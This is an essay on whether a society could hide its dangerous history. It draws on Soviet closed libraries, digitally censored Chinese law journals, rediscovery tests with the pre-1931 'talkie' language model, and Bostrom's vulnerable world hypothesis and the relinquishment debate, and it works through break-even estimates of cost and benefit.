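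The system worked quite well on ordinary readers, who could not see the full catalogue and often did not know what was missing. It even worked on some staff. The Moscow Times' *Inside the Soviet Union's Secret Erotica Collection* describes a librarian who joined the Lenin Library in the 1980s and learned about one of its hidden collections only in the 1990s, when she helped move it to another department.

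Even so, librarians made mistakes in both directions. In the 1920s some regional libraries withdrew works by Marx and Lenin, and much later a library in Leningrad left a banned history of the German invasion on its open shelves for five years. Most of what the big libraries locked away after the 1950s was foreign, so other copies were freely available abroad. The closed departments lasted about 70 years, until the party lost control and censorship ended, and many of the books then went back to readers. A new government could reverse the policy quickly because the custodians had kept the books. A society that sealed its past in the same way would depend on every later government wanting to keep it sealed.

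The third case suggests that removal doesn't always leave obvious gaps. The historian Glenn Tiffert was about to throw away his paper copies of two Chinese law journals from the 1950s because his library paid for digital versions. On a hunch, he compared them first. The digital versions lacked 63 articles from 1956 to 1958, more than 8 percent of the articles and 11 percent of the pages, according to Rebecca Tushnet's Jotwell review of his 2019 study. The missing articles included much of one side of a debate about judicial independence and the rule of law. The History News Network reports that the same 63 articles were missing from two databases where they had long been available.

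An online reader probably would not have noticed the missing articles. The tables of contents showed no omissions. One database left gaps in the page numbers, but the other didn't display page numbers. In another law journal, Tiffert found 87 percent of the pages from 1978 and 1979 missing, according to Smith. Tiffert also wrote a program that identified the targeted articles with a reported 95 percent success rate, which suggests that a censor could automate much of the work.

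Digital copying made information easier to remove in this case, although it usually makes it harder. Libraries had put the paper volumes in storage or stopped keeping them, and came to rely on a few databases that Chinese organisations controlled, so one edit changed what readers saw around the world. Few complete sets of the journals existed outside China to begin with, and Smith warns librarians that the old volumes they are thinking of pulping could be the last ones. A future society that kept nearly all its books on a few central servers would be much easier to screen than ours. But Tiffert still had his paper copies, and could name every missing article by comparing them with the databases.

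### Would people discover it again?

Even if the custodians found every copy, researchers might make the same discoveries again. In the 1920s the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled a long list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later argued that independent discovery by more than one person was the normal pattern in science, and that someone else would have made many of the discoveries credited to one person if that person had not published.

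Nuclear physics in 1940 fits this pattern, since groups in four countries separately concluded that a reactor would work. But independent discoverers have usually read the same journals, learned from similar teachers and used similar instruments, so the cases mostly show that the next step is easy to find once the earlier ones are in place. They are much weaker evidence of how long people would take to recover a whole field after losing it. The lists also leave out discoveries that nobody made twice.

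Gregor Mendel's work on heredity illustrates both points. He published it in 1866, and few scientists took much notice of it for more than 30 years. Around 1900, several botanists reached similar results, though historians still argue about how independently they worked.

How quickly researchers would rediscover the information therefore depends heavily on what the screen leaves in place. Dath ilan keeps its modern science, so its researchers know most of the earlier steps and could work out the next ones much as ours did. A screen that removed the science as well would delay them longer, but it would also remove the medicine and engineering that depend on it.

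Hiding history could still slow people down, because they would not know what had already worked. Galison notes that American and Soviet efforts to control thermonuclear weapons failed when Britain and China built them too. Britain and China knew such weapons were possible, but a screened society might not. Its engineers would also lack practical skills that had faded from disuse. But the chemists who discovered nuclear fission in 1938 had no earlier success to guide them and were not looking for a weapon.

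### What talkie can tell us

Researchers can use models trained only on old text to study rediscovery without a real society having to lose any knowledge. Levine and colleagues suggest asking whether such a model could arrive at inventions from after its cutoff date, such as a helicopter patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also mention a harder test from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed asking whether a model with no text from after 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

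Talkie has not done anything like that. In the closest published test, talkie and similar models, also trained on pre-1931 text, had to write short programs in Python, a modern programming language. They saw a few examples first and got 100 attempts at each problem. Their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. For one problem, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it falls far short of inventing the computer. Scores on the test rose slowly as the models got larger.

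Talkie's predictions are also badly wrong. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our*, it rates a second world war as unlikely and predicts that 2026 will be a world of steamships and railways.

These failures are weak evidence that lost knowledge would stay lost. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest modern models, and much of its training text came from poor scans of old print. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books performed only 30 percent as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Basic cleaning raised that to about 70 percent. Talkie also can't do experiments, and reading could not have replaced the laboratory work that revealed fission.

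We would learn more from a success, provided the answer had not leaked into the training text. If a model with no access to later work could describe a later invention, an able human reader might manage it too. The test would still differ somewhat from a history-screen, because Talkie's training text covers the history up to 1930 but not the later science, whereas a student in dath ilan learns the science but not the history. A closer test would be to train a model on modern textbooks with the history removed and ask it to work out what was missing.

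Custodians could check their own work by training a model like that on everything the public was allowed to read. If the model could infer the secret, the screen would be inadequate. But a failure to infer it would not prove that the screen was adequate, because a better model might succeed later.

### What a more capable society could change

A society with much better technology could remove several of these obstacles. Its machines could cut the history out of every document it wanted to keep, then search every connected computer for older versions. If most books existed only on central servers, there would be few independent copies to find. A world government would remove the need for a treaty, and the society could wait for the witnesses to die.

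Maintaining a sealed archive also seems possible on a very large scale. By one of Galison's rough estimates, the American government already keeps about as many classified pages as there are pages in the Library of Congress, and about four million people hold clearances to see some of them. However, officials classified most of those pages before anyone could publish them.

Better technology makes rediscovery more likely. A machine that can recognise a forbidden fact in millions of documents can probably help somebody work out the same fact from a textbook. Custodians could restrict such machines to themselves, but they would then have to control computing as well as history. They could also never prove that their search was complete, since a network search would miss an old hard drive that isn't connected.

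The custodians also could not forget what they were hiding, because somebody would have to recognise the secret and intervene when a researcher came close to finding it again. So a few people in every generation would have to learn the dangerous knowledge, keep it to themselves and choose trustworthy successors to pass it on to.

Small risks add up over such long periods. If a screen had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1 percent would give it about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 61 percent chance of lasting 500 years.

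## Would a future history-screen be worth its cost?

Even a screen that was bound to fail eventually could be worth having if it gave a society enough time, perhaps 50 years, to prepare for whatever it was hiding. Its value would also depend on how much danger it removed and what people lost by not knowing their history.

### The case for buying time

The best premise for a screen comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

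Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, and Bostrom regards this difficulty as luck. If bombs had been easy to make, the world would have had to worry about what he calls the apocalyptic residual, people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group.

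Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society changes in two ways. States would have to become much better at stopping individuals from causing it, and the world much better at solving problems that no state can solve alone. By devastation he means at least 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

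If it is true, a delay could be very valuable. Bostrom points out that postponing a dangerous technology by even a month could matter if every month without a defence carries a significant risk. He also warns that a society may have only hours or days between learning of a danger and having to control it. A supporter of a screen could argue that records must be sealed just as quickly, since a government that waits until a discovery is famous will find copies everywhere. A full screen might also hide hazards that nobody has noticed yet, which a list of dangerous documents would miss.

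The argument covers only some of the dangers Bostrom describes. He also worries about weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, harm that builds up from millions of small actions (as with climate change), and accidents. Hiding the past would do little about the first two, and it could make accidents more likely.

### What Bostrom recommends instead

Bostrom does not propose erasing history. He calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", because people would have to stop inventing almost everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He considers censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because it may be impossible to keep dangerous information from spreading and other people could rediscover it anyway.

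His general remedies are preventive policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer when someone does something suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everybody would take less than 1 percent of world output.

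Bostrom argues that the more likely his hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to build this, but he doesn't say that governments should build it now. He mostly leaves the opposing arguments for others to weigh. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often miss that his argument is conditional. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) examines Bostrom's assumptions and the costs of surveillance, and concludes that watching the whole world in real time is not currently a good idea.

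A history-screen would need much of the strong policing and global governance that Bostrom thinks would together be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities and let research continue safely. The governance would keep governments in line, and the policing would catch people who kept old books. A society able to run a screen would therefore have much less need for one. The screen might still be useful if it reduced police surveillance by more than its own enforcement added.

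### A break-even example

These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one over 50 years is about 4.9 percent. A screen that halves the yearly chance would lower the 50-year chance by about 2.4 percentage points, to about 2.5 percent.

If the catastrophe would kill 15 percent of eight billion people, or 1.2 billion, the screen would save about 29 million lives on average over the 50 years, or roughly 600,000 a year. The benefit would be even larger if the catastrophe also prevented future generations from living.

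But the gain disappears if the screen creates an equally severe new risk of 0.05 percent a year. The custodians might become permanent tyrants, or people might repeat a fatal mistake because they have never heard of it. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so a supporter and an opponent could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the new risk is large enough to cancel the gain.

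The screen is much less worthwhile if someone rediscovers the knowledge early. In the table, the screen halves the risk until rediscovery, and the risk then returns to 0.1 percent a year. The last column shows how much added yearly risk from the screen's side effects would cancel the gain if those effects lasted all 50 years.

| Rediscovery | Total risk over 50 years | Gain (percentage points) | Added yearly risk that cancels the gain |
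|---|---|---|---|
| None within 50 years | 2.5% | 2.4 | 0.05% |
| After 25 years | 3.7% | 1.2 | 0.025% |
| After 10 years | 4.4% | 0.5 | 0.01% |

The side effects could easily last longer than the secret. Custodians who had gained great power would not have to give it up when a researcher found what they were hiding, and they might not even know about the discovery. If the secret got out after ten years but the screen went on adding 0.05 percent a year to the risk, the total risk would be about 6.8 percent, higher than with no screen.

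Assuming that a screen would halve the risk is also generous. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the danger from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because one such person may be enough if the technology is sufficiently powerful. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of capable people who learn a method. If a screen cut the yearly risk by a tenth, its benefit would be only about half a percentage point, even if nobody rediscovered anything for 50 years.

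### What people would lose

Old records help people avoid repeating accidents. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of six megatons of TNT, or eight at most. It released fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom uses the test to argue that experts can overlook something important in a calculation on which many lives depend. He also relies on historians who, after the Cold War, used newly opened archives and the testimony of retired officials to show how often the world had come close to nuclear war.

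Custodians could publish the lessons of history without the stories behind them. An engineer can follow a rule about safety margins without knowing about the deaths that led to it. But she'd find it harder to tell when the rule no longer applied, and voters would have less reason to pay for precautions. A generation that had never heard of Hiroshima, for example, might not see why uranium should be guarded. Bostrom expects people to accept drastic measures much more readily after a few spectacular warnings.

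The historical record also contains evidence of crimes. Without it, victims could not prove what had happened to them, and their descendants could not claim stolen land. The governments with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to support a screen, and they could describe it as protection against weapons.

Even if the screen didn't lead to tyranny, it could weaken science enough to cancel its benefit. About 60 million people die each year. If losing old medical records and the results of failed experiments slowed medicine enough to raise that number by 1 percent, there would be 600,000 more deaths a year, which matches the number of lives the screen saved on average in the example. Custodians could reduce this loss by copying useful results into new textbooks.

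### Custodians whom nobody can check

Auditors found the mistakes in the National Archives withdrawals because they were allowed to read the records and publish their findings. Under a history-screen, anyone who knew enough to audit the custodians would also have to keep the secret. Howard Morland made a similar complaint about nuclear secrecy in 1979, objecting to "the power of a few designated 'experts' to declare some topics off-limits".

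Even a trustworthy group can lose control of what it guards. According to Bostrom, the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. He discusses ways to divide control of a surveillance system so that several independent groups must agree before anyone can use it. Custodians could divide the keys to an archive in the same way. This would make it harder for one faction to open the archive, but outsiders still couldn't judge whether the contents justified closing it.

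The worst outcome would be a tyranny that nobody could end. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, its leaders might never let anyone try an alternative that could show people a better way. A screen would make this worse, because people would not know that their ancestors had lived under other governments or overthrown some of them.

Tyranny might also produce the people the screen was meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who would like to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel can't show how common such people are. But if Ćirković is right, an oppressive screen would increase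 the number of potential attackers, even as it hid weapons from them.

The custodians would also have to decide how much to lie. A government can keep a secret while admitting that it has one, and in dath ilan everyone knows that the Screen exists. A volunteer in a medical trial may agree not to know which treatment she is getting, but she can leave, she usually learns the answer afterwards, and an ethics board has reviewed the plan. People born behind a screen would have none of these protections. To hide even the fact that something was missing, the custodians would have to invent a false past, which every teacher would spread, knowingly or not.

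A supporter might answer that future children can't consent to dying in an attack either, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks consent settles the matter. But it doesn't excuse secrecy that fails to reduce the danger, and the children couldn't find out whether the secrecy had worked.

### Is some knowledge better left undiscovered?

People had a version of this argument in 2000, about research that nobody had yet done. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired that he feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) might produce machines and organisms that could copy themselves, and might let individuals cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up certain technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

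Joy's argument supports stopping research early more than it supports hiding history. He wrote that ideas can't be put back in a box and can be freely copied, so he wanted people to act before a discovery was made. He took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and from the 1972 treaty that followed. But the Soviet Union joined that treaty and secretly kept its weapons programme. The treaty also banned weapons but left biologists free to study disease.

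The philosopher Max More replied in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large benefits. If only responsible people gave them up, he argued, the most dangerous people would have the advantage. This objection is even stronger against a history-screen, because a country that secretly kept its library would already have the discoveries that a country breaking a research ban would still have to make.

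Other critics doubted that anyone could tell which knowledge to give up. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, pointed out that people still couldn't agree on whether cars had been good for society, according to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) gives examples of confident predictions that failed. In 1940 a physicist expected families to have their own nuclear power supplies. As late as 1974, experts predicted about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100.

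Brown and Duguid think predictions like these fail because people look only at the technology and forget that society can resist it. In the late 1990s genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable, until European regulators, Indian protesters and worried shoppers slowed them down. The public can resist this way only if it knows what companies are doing and what went wrong before. Custodians who hid a technology's history would weaken one of the ordinary ways of controlling it.

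*Weapons and Hope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the physicist Freeman Dyson also opposed Joy. Dyson pointed to biologists who had assessed the dangers of new genetic methods and given up some uses without stopping research. He also borrowed an argument from John Milton, who in 1644 opposed Parliament's attempt to control printing. Milton admitted that books could do great mischief but thought the authorities should deal with misuse after it happened. Waiting for misuse is a good policy for pamphlets but would be a poor one for a weapon that could kill millions of people on its first use.

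Some of Joy's critics accepted narrower limits. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, but Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* quotes him as favouring "relinquishment at the right level". More also saw a place for voluntarily avoiding especially dangerous methods when safer ones exist. So they disagreed with Joy partly about how much to give up. Selective removal raises the same question for knowledge people already have.

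### The alternatives on the same terms

A full screen has to do better than other ways of reducing the same danger, not just better than doing nothing. The alternatives differ most in what happens after someone rediscovers the knowledge.

| Measure | What people can still read | After rediscovery | Main danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history-screen | Science without the past | Little protection remains | Permanent, unchecked power |
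| Selective removal | Nearly everything | Little protection remains for that item | A leaked list of dangerous works |
| Sealed archive with an opening date | The past, after a wait | Little protection remains | Opening too early, or repeated extensions |
| Control of materials and equipment | Everything | Works if the materials are scarce | Intrusive checks on laboratories and buyers |
| Stronger defences | Everything | Still works | Some defences could be used as weapons |

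Selective removal may not achieve much, but it also has much smaller drawbacks than a full screen. If it cut the yearly risk by only a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, with no side effects, it would still be better than a screen that halved the risk to 0.05 percent but added more than 0.04 percent a year of new risk.

A fixed opening date would deal with part of the custodian problem. Officials who knew that historians would read their files in 50 years would have some reason to behave well, and a society that regretted the seal could recover its history. But a weapon design doesn't become safe on a particular date. A government could require a public vote before extending the seal, but the voters would have to decide without knowing what was in the archive. A fixed date is most useful when people expect to have a defence by then.

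Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence for controlling materials. The Livermore physicists designed a bomb from public sources, yet when Bostrom wrote in 2019, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and nobody believed that a non-state group had ever had one. He partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium must explain much of the rest, which is why he would discourage research into easier ways to enrich uranium.

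Biology is harder to control through its materials, because they are more common. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. He also notes that people can get around existing controls on dangerous microbes by finding a country with laxer rules, and that officials concentrate on samples even though information and equipment increasingly matter more. Material controls would fail completely in his imaginary case of a bomb made from glass and batteries.

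Defences are the only measure on the list that would also help against accidents and natural disease. Bostrom recommends better monitoring of outbreaks, stronger public health services and better air filters. If such defences took ten years to build and then halved the risk, they would gain about 1.9 percentage points over 50 years, nearly as much as a perfect screen. Joy thought that shields against the new technologies would come too late and could be as dangerous as the threats. He may be right about some shields, such as a swarm of tiny machines released to hunt other tiny machines, but an air filter seems hard to turn into a weapon. Some threats may have no good defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons could be one.

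Governments can also combine these measures, which reduces what a screen could add. If material controls and defences together cut the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.04 percent, a screen that halved the remaining risk would lower it by only another 0.02 percentage points. A smaller side effect could then cancel the screen's benefit. The screen would also compete with defences for money and talent. Kurzweil warns in *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (Kurzweil Library, 2003) that trying to give up whole technologies would distract people from building protection against them.

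### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about whether a black ball exists. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Ćirković thinks that instead of waiting for a surprise, researchers could map which technologies depend on which others and identify the dangerous ones early. Such a map would help governments choose narrow controls, though it would also show an attacker where to look. A discovery that let one person kill thousands with ordinary household goods would strengthen the case for drastic measures, but not necessarily for a screen, because the knowledge might already be public by then.

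People also disagree about whether defenders or attackers would make better use of the delay. A supporter has to believe that scientists cut off from their own history could still develop vaccines and safer buildings before somebody rediscovered the hidden knowledge. If they never develop these defences, a temporary screen only postpones the danger, and a permanent one requires every future generation of custodians to be competent and honest. Postponement would still benefit the people who live during those years, but most of the argument for it depends on developing defences in that time.

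The last disagreement is about values, so better estimates would not settle it. Joy thought that if open access to knowledge put everyone in danger of extinction, people should reconsider even a principle they had held since ancient times. But More denied that survival should always come first, and wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge. Someone who agrees with More could therefore reject a screen that easily passed the break-even test, while someone who agrees with Joy might accept one that barely passed, if they trusted the custodians to report the numbers honestly.
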